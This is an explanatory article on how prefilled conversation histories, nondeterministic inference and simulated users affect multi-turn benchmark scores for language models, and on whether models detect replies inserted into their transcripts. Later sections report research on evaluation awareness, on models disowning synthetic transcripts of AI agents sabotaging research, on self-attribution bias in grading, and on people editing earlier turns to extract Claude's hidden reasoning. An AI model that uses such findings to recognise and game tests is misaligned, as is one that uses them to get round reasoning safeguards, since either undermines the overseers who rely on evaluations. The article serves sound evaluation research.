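In English, Llama-3.1-8B leads Qwen2.5-72B by 3.4 points when each model's history contains its own replies, but trails it by 2.9 points when both histories contain ChatGPT-4o's replies. No other models change order in either language. In Chinese, the differences between models shrink with the shared history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama-3.1-8B falls from 15.7 points to 8.6.

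Xiang and colleagues say the benefit was especially clear in small models, because the history provides examples. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-72B gained the most in English. Most of this gain came from role-play style. The model's score for emotional expression rose from 68.3 to 84.4, and its score for not revealing that it is an AI rose from 68.5 to 81.5. Llama-3.1-8B already scored 83.1 for emotional expression with its own history, so it had less to gain from ChatGPT-4o's lively replies.

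Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers, including its own. A constant preference for its own answers would raise its scores in both conditions, so such a preference could not explain the change between them. However, the 2.9-point lead after the reversal is small, and the tables give no margins of error.

The size of the gain also depends on how far a model was behind ChatGPT-4o to begin with. If J is again a model's score on its own history, let J_s be the same score for the source model, and *f* the share of the gap between them that closes when the model reads the source's replies. Then

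V(source's history) = J + *f* · (J_s − J).

ChatGPT-4o scored 82.3 in Chinese, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four models each closed between 49% and 56% of their gap to ChatGPT-4o. If *f*, the fraction of the gap closed, is the same for two models, a shared history preserves their order and multiplies the difference between their scores by 1 − *f*. In English, where ChatGPT-4o scored 80.7, Llama-3.1-8B closed only 19% of its gap and Qwen2.5-72B closed 65%, so the two models swapped places.

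Shrinkage that is equal for all models only makes differences harder to detect, and testers can adjust for it. Unequal shrinkage is the main threat to fairness because testers can detect it only by also running the models on their own histories.

### Histories from nine different models

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of the source model more systematically. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and either the same model or a different one wrote the last. They tested all 81 combinations of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

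One of these was Multi-IF, in which each of three user messages adds requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. For three of the possible histories, the table gives the percentage of conversations that met all the requirements.

| Model that wrote the last reply | Own history | Claude Sonnet 4.5's history | GPT-5-nano's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
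| GPT-5.2 | 47.5 | 50.5 | 44.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.4 | 43.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.9 | 42.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 33.3 | 46.5 | 33.3 |

GPT-5-nano ranks last when continuing its own history but ties for third when continuing Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the score also counts how well the model that wrote the history met the earlier requirements, so GPT-5-nano gets some credit for Sonnet's work.

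The strength of the source model doesn't fully explain the gain. Qwen2.5-72B itself scored 34.3%, yet its history raised GPT-5-nano's score to 45.5%, well above either model's own score. The formula with *f* cannot describe this case. Histories from all eight other models raised GPT-5-nano's score by 6 to 13 points, so its own early replies were probably unusually harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell with every other model's history, by up to 4.5 points, although none of these drops was statistically significant.

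The second benchmark, CoQA, avoids the problem of shared credit because Khraishi and colleagues scored only the last of ten answers, and the effects were smaller. When each model had its own history, DeepSeek-V3.2 led Qwen2.5-72B by 5.0 F1 points. DeepSeek did worse with every other model's history and Qwen did better, so the lead almost disappeared. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's history, Qwen was 0.7 points ahead. The passage containing the answers was in the context throughout, so the models lost no information.

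Changing the source model had a statistically significant effect in 18 of 72 cases on Multi-IF and 16 of 72 on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark. Models also did not generally score higher with their own replies in the history, since 41 of the 72 changes on Multi-IF raised the score.

Khraishi and colleagues then split the effect of each change into parts:

Δ(A → B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε.

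A is the source model, B is the model that writes the last reply, and μ is the average effect. The term α_A describes how good A's histories are for other models in general, β_B describes how well B does with other models' histories in general, and ε covers whatever is specific to the pair. Without ε, the formula predicted 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF for combinations left out of the calculation.

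This has a consequence for fairness that the paper does not discuss. If models B and C both read A's history, the difference between their scores is

(J_B − J_C) + (β_B − β_C) + (ε_AB − ε_AC).

The term α_A drops out because a good or bad source shifts both models' scores equally. The ranking therefore depends more on whether the test uses other models' histories than on which model supplies them. On Multi-IF, β was about +7.8 points for GPT-5-nano and −4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which narrows the 13-point gap between them by 12 points. The pair-specific term can still change which model ranks first when the top scores are close. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.2 when each had its own replies in its history, but lower, 48.0% to 51.0%, when both had Claude Haiku 4.5's.

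### Habits as well as correct answers

A strong source model's history may help because it contains fewer mistakes. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tried to separate this effect from the influence of the source's way of working. They studied agents that complete a series of related tasks, such as buying compatible items within one budget. Partway through, they replaced one model with another, which continued from the first model's record.

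In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B outscored the smaller Qwen3.5-4B by nearly 50 points. The smaller model gained about 35 points when it continued from the larger model's record, so *f* was about 0.7. In one case, both records contained the same correct purchases. When the smaller model continued from its own record, it searched with short product names and bought the wrong item. When it continued from the larger model's record, it wrote more detailed searches and bought the right one.

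Across 18 combinations of source, recipient and type of task, the change in the recipient's score correlated with the gap between the two models' scores at *r* = 0.93. The correlation was still 0.91 when Choi and colleagues compared only records with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures. Part of the correlation arises because both quantities subtract the recipient's own score, so if that score is low by chance, both rise. This effect is unlikely to explain gains as large as 35 points.

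Qwen3.5-27B also picked up the small model's bad habits. When it continued the small model's record, it mentioned the budget and checked its choices much less often, almost as rarely as the small model did. The records were matched on earlier successes but may have differed in quality in other ways, so the study can't show how much of the change in scores came from habits alone.

Scores also depend on whether the history includes the source model's reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 28.6 across shopping, travel planning and web search when given Qwen3.5-27B's full history, but only 12.5 when the reasoning was removed. Two testers who use the same source model can therefore get very different results if only one includes its reasoning.

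### Swapping histories when two models disagree

On 200 matched TurnFlow cases, Chen and colleagues found similar pass rates in a replay (35.0%) and with a reactive user (36.5%). On the same cases, models passed 32.5% with final-turn scoring and 43.5% with *fixed disclosure*, in which templates state the user's facts and no language model plays the user. The researchers attribute the 43.5% rate to how plainly the templates present those facts. Models passed only eight more cases with the reactive user than with final-turn scoring.

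These averages hide large changes in individual cases. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the reactive user. They then gave one of the two models, the target, either the other model's whole history or only the user's messages from it. As a control, they gave models material from the models' own conversations. The table shows how often the target's verdict changed.

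| Material given to the target | Target had failed, source had passed | Target had passed, source had failed | Control: the model's own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the results of reused conversations depend on the source model. But they picked the pairs because the models disagreed, which limits what the percentages can show. There are only two possible verdicts, so when the models start out disagreeing, any change is toward the source model's verdict. The percentages also don't cover scenarios on which both models passed or both failed, so they aren't the share of all verdicts that would change.

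The paper does not state the number of pairs. The four percentages for other models' material match 22, 26, 30 and 29 out of 48, and 48 is the smallest number that produces all four. The control's 3.6% doesn't fit 48, so it must have had a different number of cases. With 48 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would run from about 48% to 75%, well above the control's 3.6%. But in one direction the whole history changed only eight more verdicts than the user's messages alone, and in the other only three more. The source's replies may therefore have added little to the effect of its user's messages.

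The control rules out several simpler explanations. Few verdicts change just from freezing a conversation and running it again, or from randomness in the grading or the final reply. Verdicts also rarely changed in the version with only the user's messages, even though the model wrote all of its earlier replies again.

The control does not measure how much a model's conversations vary from one complete run to the next. A model might warn the user early in half of its conversations and pass only in those. Replacing the history from a failed run with one of its own successful histories would then change its verdict, with no other model involved. A test could swap the histories of two conversations by the same model that ended in opposite verdicts. If the verdicts changed about 60% of the time, the effect would come from the course of the conversation, regardless of who wrote it.

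Either way, a single shared history can decide whether a model passes, and the earlier formula shows how this can happen even when averages are nearly equal. The gap between the source's and target's pass rates equals the share of scenarios that only the source passed minus the share that only the target passed. If the source's histories change the target's verdicts in about 60% of each group and all other verdicts stay the same, the target closes about 60% of the gap. Two models with equal pass rates would see no change in their averages, while a model that passes 30% would rise to 42% with the histories of one that passes 50%. Nobody has tested whether the other verdicts do stay the same.

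### Is a reactive user any fairer?

Like a shared history, a simulated user may favor some models. Jia and colleagues mention *family bias*, in which a language model favors the output of related models. A simulated user that responds more helpfully to familiar wording would give related models an easier conversation.

TurnFlow's fixed rules ignore how a reply was worded, so two models that break the same constraint in different ways should receive the same correction. Chen and colleagues checked by hand whether the user still delivered the intended test. A conversation passed if the final request came at the right point, the user had disclosed the key facts, and nothing gave away the answer or contradicted the scenario.

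With TurnFlow's simulated user, 35 of 40 conversations passed. The number fell to 14 when the user's moves were fixed in advance and a language model worded them, and to 3 when a language model received the whole scenario and decided what to reveal. In one scenario, the tested model had to notice that the user leaves the office at 4:15 but has a call at 4:30. The user with fixed moves never mentioned leaving at 4:15, so no model could have found the conflict.

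Five of the 40 conversations in this check failed, but the simulated users all talked to the same model. The check therefore can't show whether such failures would be equally common across models, and a fair comparison depends on that.

Chen and colleagues also changed the language model that generates the user's turns, on 100 scenarios. The table below gives the pass rates, with the paper's abbreviated model names expanded to their likely full names.

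| Model that played the user | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43% | 36% | 33% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 34% | 33% | 29% |

No pass rate changed by more than 4 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro was last even when another Gemini model played the user, so there is no sign of a large family bias. But GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 4 points to 1 when a DeepSeek model played the user, and a bias of a few points would be hard to detect with 100 scenarios. The rules for choosing the user's moves never changed, and different rules might produce a different ranking.

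## How repeatable are the scores?

Repeating a test can mean regenerating the whole conversation or only the last reply, as in Chen and colleagues' control on TurnFlow. A repeat can hold up to three things fixed. The *input text* is everything the model reads before it writes the graded reply. The *conversation path* is the series of messages and replies that led to the graded reply. The *population of paths* is all the conversations the model could have with a given user, each with its own probability (P in the notation of the first section).

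A prefilled history fixes both the path and the input text. A self-generated test draws a new path on every run from the population of possible paths, and that population stays the same only if the model, the user and the settings do. Even when the path is the same, the input text can differ, for instance if the test software puts the current date in the system message.

### Why identical input can give different output

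A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same reply.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different replies to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common reply appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match word for word less than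 8% of the time.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order of additions, and it depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can't control. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because an identical batch gives an identical result every time.

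These tiny rounding differences can change the chosen token when the two highest-scoring candidates are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). At temperatures above 0, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the random choices repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this does not remove the effect of the batch.

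Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Testers can make this change only if they run the model themselves. On some commercial models, they can't rely on temperature 0 either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out, and some values return an error.

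With a prefilled history, this variation affects only the graded reply, but in a self-generated conversation it can also affect later replies, because each reply becomes part of the next input. In the Lisbon example, the reply at turn 2 might list prices in Canadian dollars in one run and only offer to look up prices in another. The list gives the model an example to follow at turn 3, so the euros may appear only in the run without the list. If each of the five earlier replies had a 10% chance of differing in a way that matters, a rerun would have no such differences 59% of the time.

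A reactive user can widen the difference by asking a new question. This kind of branching may partly explain why Laban and colleagues' measure of unreliability more than doubled when they spread an instruction over several turns.

### What ten runs on a fixed history leave out

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and scores each final reply from 0 to 1. Within a scenario, the variance of the score from run to run has two parts:

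total variance = path variance + sampling variance.

The path variance is the variance of V(*h*) over the histories the model might produce. The sampling variance is the average variance of the score when the history stays the same. Let the path variance be 0.06 and the sampling variance 0.04 in every scenario.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an average. For one run, it is √(0.04 / 100) = 0.020 on fixed histories and √(0.10 / 100) = 0.032 on self-generated histories. Averaging ten runs divides both figures by √10, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from choosing one path per scenario for the fixed histories, which is √(0.06 / 100) = 0.024.

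| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated histories: error from repetition | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Fixed histories: error from repetition | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Fixed histories: error from the choice of paths | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The fixed histories give the more precise estimate of how the model performs after those 100 particular histories. As an estimate of J, they are no better than self-generated histories after one run and much worse after ten, even if the tester recorded them from the tested model. Their two errors combine to 0.032 after one run and 0.025 after ten, compared with 0.010 for ten self-generated runs. If two testers each recorded one path per scenario and ran it ten times, both would report a standard error of 0.6 points, but their averages could easily differ by 3 or 4 points. If another model wrote the histories, any systematic difference between V and J adds to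 the error, and repetition does not reduce that either.

The variances in this example are invented, and the path's share may be smaller in practice. The first model in the Lisbon example slips in 30% of its conversations, and a slip lowers its chance of passing from 90% to 50%. Its path variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.034. Its sampling variance is 0.138, because results vary between runs even when the history is fixed. With 100 such scenarios and ten runs on each fixed history, the choice of paths would still contribute a larger standard error (0.018) than the variation between runs (0.012).

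A tester can estimate how much scores vary between runs, and between last replies within a run, by running each scenario several times from the beginning and sampling several last replies each time. The choice of history affects comparisons between models less than it affects individual scores, because a history that is hard for both models lowers both scores.

More scenarios reduce both kinds of error. Jia and colleagues checked how many EvolIF conversations they needed by comparing scores from 30 conversations with scores from all 150. The two sets correlated at 0.98 across ten models, though overlap would account for part of this if the 30 belong to the 150. GPT-5 stayed first, but its score fell from 71.2% to 66.4%. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which were about 3 points apart on 30 conversations, swapped places on 150. A small test can separate strong models from weak ones, but the exact scores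 are less dependable.

### Simulated users as stand-ins for people

A reactive test's scores also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost in Simulation* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and a program checks the result. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate on 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a larger change than any in TurnFlow's simulator swap. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, with standard deviations of more than 3 points. More runs with a single simulator would make its average more precise but would not reveal the difference between simulators.

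In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, at rates of up to 77.8%. These simulators tended to give all the details at once, stay polite, and quietly change their approach when the agent made a mistake. Short messages made up 29% of people's messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

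The team also combined six measures of how closely simulators resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

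The success rates themselves need some caution because they come from τ-bench's automatic check. When people reviewed the conversations that failed this check, they judged 70.6% of them successful.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse or better than it does with people. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States attempt 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Selection probably explains part of the first gap, because an agent can fail a task five times by bad luck. The simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

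*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends validating a simulated user before relying on its conversations, like any other part of a measurement. But the available checks are incomplete. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as stopping too early, pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work, and applied the checks from four earlier studies, including SimulatorArena and SWE-Together. No study's checks detected more than six of the ten, and some combined scores were better for simulators that approved broken work.

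All four sets of checks missed a simulator instructed to favor one agent, although this bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. The bias would recur on every run, so the wrong ranking would be highly repeatable. The team's own checks detected all ten faults, but the same researchers designed both the checks and the faults, so the checks might still miss other faults. When the researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

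### How the tests age

A published transcript can end up in the training data of later models. For a prefilled test, that may expose the entire input, along with the reference answer or grading rules if the tester published those too. A self-generated test exposes less because each model produces its own replies, but a model can still learn from the published user messages and tasks.

The model that plays the user may also have seen the test. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was an easier customer because it was more capable or because τ-bench was in its training data. They chose GPT-4o as the agent partly because OpenAI released it a month before the benchmark appeared. Jia and colleagues point out that if testers replace old conversations with new ones, they have to pay to run every earlier model again.

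Prefilled histories also preserve the style and mistakes of the models that wrote them. Six models played the assistant in MultiChallenge's drafts, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has been unavailable since October 2025. The finished transcripts still work, but nobody can extend them with new replies from that model. Because the transcripts come from 2024 models, they may resemble a current model's own conversations less and less.

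A reactive test can stop working when a provider withdraws the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues considered Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench study had used, but it had already been retired. A tester can guard against this by storing an open-weight simulator, though Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same computation may give a different result on another processor or software version. A tester who has to change simulators can run a few agents with both and measure how much the scores shift.

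### Reasoning that a transcript leaves out

Leaving hidden reasoning out of a transcript can lower scores sharply, as it did in Choi and colleagues' experiments. How much is missing depends on the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version from around the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the visible text carries over between steps but the reasoning does not. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, some Claude models by default keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while others keep only the last turn's. Claude also skips reasoning on some turns, so an earlier reply without any is not unusual in itself.

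Editing a recorded conversation is harder. If a tester changes the euros at turn 3 to dollars and sends the conversation back to Claude Fable 5.2 with its original encrypted reasoning, the service returns an error because the reasoning from later turns no longer matches the messages before it. Anthropic added this check to hinder *distillation*, or training another model on Claude's output, because people could edit earlier turns to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning.

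The tester can ask the service to drop the affected reasoning instead. The edited conversation then differs from the original in both its prices and its missing reasoning. To measure the effect of the prices alone, the tester also has to remove the same reasoning from the original. Anthropic does not allow reasoning to be switched off throughout on Fable 5.2.

Sharing a transcript creates a similar problem. Encrypted reasoning from Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a second laboratory reruns a published conversation from an unlinked account, the service drops the reasoning without returning an error. The model then receives different input in the two laboratories, even though both sent the same file.

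Google's rules matter most for agents that use tools. Gemini models can return an encrypted record of their reasoning, and Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to send it back when a Gemini 3 model calls a tool, or the request fails. Tool calls copied from another model may have no such record. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* provides a placeholder that bypasses the check, but only as a last resort, because it lowers the model's performance. A prefilled history with another model's tool calls may therefore lower Gemini 3's score even if those calls were correct.

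## Can models tell that the earlier replies are not theirs?

The wording of the replies, like a missing reasoning record, may be a sign that a history came from elsewhere. Suppose a prefilled history for the Lisbon conversation gives museum prices in euros. The model might continue in euros if it treats that reply as its own, but if it treats the reply as someone else's, it might ignore it, correct it, or suspect that it is being tested. In the latter case, its answer about Sintra would not show how it continues its own conversations.

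A model can judge whether it wrote an earlier reply only from the text and any hidden reasoning, so it has little to notice when an inserted reply is one it could easily have written. *Prefill awareness*, a model's ability to tell text it produced from text that someone inserted or edited, therefore matters most for histories that the model would rarely produce, where V(*h*) was already a poor guide to J.

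### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,527 trivial questions written by GPT-5, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. The researchers avoided serious subjects because a model may reject a harmful statement without noticing that someone inserted it. Each model answered seven wordings of every question, and the researchers kept only those questions on which it made the same choice every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences to take part, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had 652.

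The researchers then inserted text favoring the option that the model normally rejects. They put it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. Only the complete earlier reply counts as a prefilled history.

*Detection* means that the model says it did not write all the assistant text when asked afterwards. *Resistance* means that the model moves away from the inserted choice, whether or not it mentions the insertion. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

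| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" when nothing had been inserted, but it detected only 9% of the inserted earlier replies. It neither detected nor resisted about 63% of them.

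Across all models and types of insertion, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08), so a model may return to its usual answer without noticing the insertion. In a test with moral questions, an inserted reply claimed that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this verdict but accepted the reply as its own mistake, saying that its first response had been "overthinking it".

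That test used 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power. When the inserted text was in the reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% on the trivial questions to 87% on these. Its detection score fell from 67% to 53%, where 50% is chance. Among 493 answers in which it resisted, essentially none identified the text as inserted.

A model's tendency to reject inserted mistakes can distort a test even if the model does not detect that they were inserted. If a mistake conflicts strongly with the model's usual answers, the model may abandon it immediately, and the result will be weak evidence about the subtler mistakes it makes in its own conversations.

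### The question can create the suspicion

The 9% figure depends on how the researchers asked. Their standard question required an immediate answer and mentioned that someone might have inserted text. When they let Opus 4.5 reason first, or explained how insertion works and what signs to look for, its detection score for earlier replies rose from near chance to between 69% and 72%. When the question didn't mention insertion, the score stayed near chance.

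The higher scores show what the model can work out once someone raises the possibility, but not whether it had the same suspicion while writing its reply. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this point about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test doesn't reveal what it recognized when it first responded.

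Warning a model beforehand that earlier replies may have been inserted changes the behavior being tested. When Wang and colleagues used the system message to warn Opus 4.5 about insertions, its resistance to them rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the inserted text was. The warning also caused false alarms: when the earlier reply was genuine, the model departed from it 12% of the time, up from 1%. A tester who wants to measure detection should therefore ask about insertions only after the model has written the graded reply.

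### Style affects detection, and preferences affect resistance

In the main experiment, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for a particular option. The detection rates of 9% to 35% are therefore for text in roughly the model's own style, whereas most prefilled histories come from another model.

To measure the effect of style, the researchers had four other models reword the insertions without changing the arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection (the chance of detecting an insertion divided by the chance of missing it) by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the ratio for Opus 4.5 also held for earlier replies, its detection rate would rise from 9% to roughly 30%. Rewording didn't affect detection by Gemini 3 Flash, and it had almost no consistent effect on resistance.

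Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed or supported the model's usual choice. For all eight models, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed that choice. Opus 4.5 also resisted more when its preference was more consistent, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

Two further results suggest that style affects detection. When Opus 4.5 had five of its ordinary replies to imitate while writing the insertions, its detection rate for inserted earlier replies fell from 9% to zero. Some models that otherwise seemed unable to detect insertions could do so when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 96% of insertions in babyish internet slang but only 1% of those in capital letters. Qwen3 Coder missed nearly all of both, so some models are much less sensitive than others.

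Style may also become more revealing as a conversation goes on. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the model that wrote a reply, and they were right 59% of the time at turn 2 and 85% at turn 4. Ordinary preferences can identify a model too. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a program picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using only forty short answers to requests such as naming a color or a fruit. The text therefore contains clues to its source, although a chat model may not use them.

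When Opus 4.5 correctly detected that earlier replies were not its own, 69% of its explanations cited a voice unlike its own, and 50% cited a contradiction, usually between the inserted reply and its final answer. The model had created that contradiction by changing its position. Because the researchers asked about the earlier replies after the model had answered, resisting an inserted reply can give the model evidence that the reply is not its own. A model's explanation is also only a rough guide to what determined its answer.

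### One replaced reply in a conversation

Wang and colleagues also ran a test with longer conversations, using 198 from two public collections, OASST1 and HH-RLHF. They made 14 versions of each, for a total of 2,772 items. Two versions kept the original replies. In the other 12, one assistant reply came from a different source, usually one of six language models.

Fourteen models rated from 0 to 100 how likely a particular reply was to have a different source from the other assistant replies. The researchers scored these ratings by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

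| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below chance because they tended to find the original replies more suspicious. Each model detected replacements about equally well regardless of their source.

This experiment tests whether a model can spot a reply that came from a different source than the rest, not whether it recognizes its own replies. None of the tested models wrote the original conversations. Six of them wrote replacement replies, so the "foreign" reply was sometimes the only one the tested model had written. A typical prefilled history from a single source has no such mismatched reply, so these scores don't directly apply to it.

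When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of any model's responses mentioned tampering, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned it. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier post by four of the same researchers, also found that models rarely raise the subject unprompted.

But an inserted reply can affect a model that doesn't mention it. In one conversation about crime near an address in Virginia, the assistant's replies were short and casual until a formal, numbered list from GPT-4o-mini appeared. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 85 out of 100. When told to continue the conversation, it didn't mention the change and wrote in the list's formal style. In another conversation, it rated the probability that an off-topic reply about a software tool had been inserted at 100, but ignored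 that reply without comment when continuing. A tester who searches for remarks about tampering would miss both cases.

### Whole histories from the same model or another

Another experiment is more relevant to the choice between prefilled and self-generated histories. Six models produced complete transcripts, and each then had to say whether a transcript was its own. The transcripts included everyday chats with a simulated user, on subjects such as gardening, and attempts to fix software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark.

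The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of its own transcripts that a model labeled as its own and the percentage of others' transcripts that it labeled as not its own. Random guessing would score 50%. The researchers either did not mention insertion or explained in detail how it works.

| Model | Chat: not mentioned | Chat: explained | Coding: not mentioned | Coding: explained |
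|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 52 | 54 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 59 | 53 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 55 | 77 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 73 | 42 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 50 | 55 | 46 |

On everyday chats, most of these models stayed close to chance even when given a detailed explanation, which is reassuring for ordinary tests with prefilled histories. The Claude models did better on coding transcripts, though their scores might have been lower if the researchers had included transcripts from other Claude models in the comparison. GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding transcripts.

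These scores may reflect cues other than a model's recognition of its own writing. The simulated user adapted to each reply, so the user's messages differed between chats along with the model's replies. Coding transcripts also differed in length, tool use and success.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the attempt had worked. Gemini said that it remembered "the whole thinking process" of a successful session that was actually Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khullar and colleagues, *Self-attribution bias*, that found a related bias in grading. Models judged actions more favorably when the actions appeared to be their own than when identical actions came from elsewhere.

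Formatting also gave the models clues. When the test software reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The models received these tags, but people reading the transcripts in the software's viewer couldn't see them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that a message wasn't its own, and removing them changed how it attributed chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Testers can catch this fault only by inspecting the exact request sent to the model, and if they miss it, they may mistake it for self-recognition.

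### Why 88% is hard to interpret

Opus 4.5 also said "not me" in 88% of cases in a test with 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. The researchers had the model continue each transcript, then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Safety tests that start mid-conversation often use transcripts like these.

All of those answers were correct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the transcripts. But the test didn't include similar misconduct by Opus 4.5 for comparison, since researchers can't easily get the model to produce such transcripts on its own. If Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its answers would reflect what the transcripts contain rather than who wrote them.

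That possibility is realistic, because Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding sessions in a comparison of successful and failed ones. The zero false-positive rate from the trivial questions can't replace the missing evidence either, because those conversations contained nothing that a model would have reason to disown.

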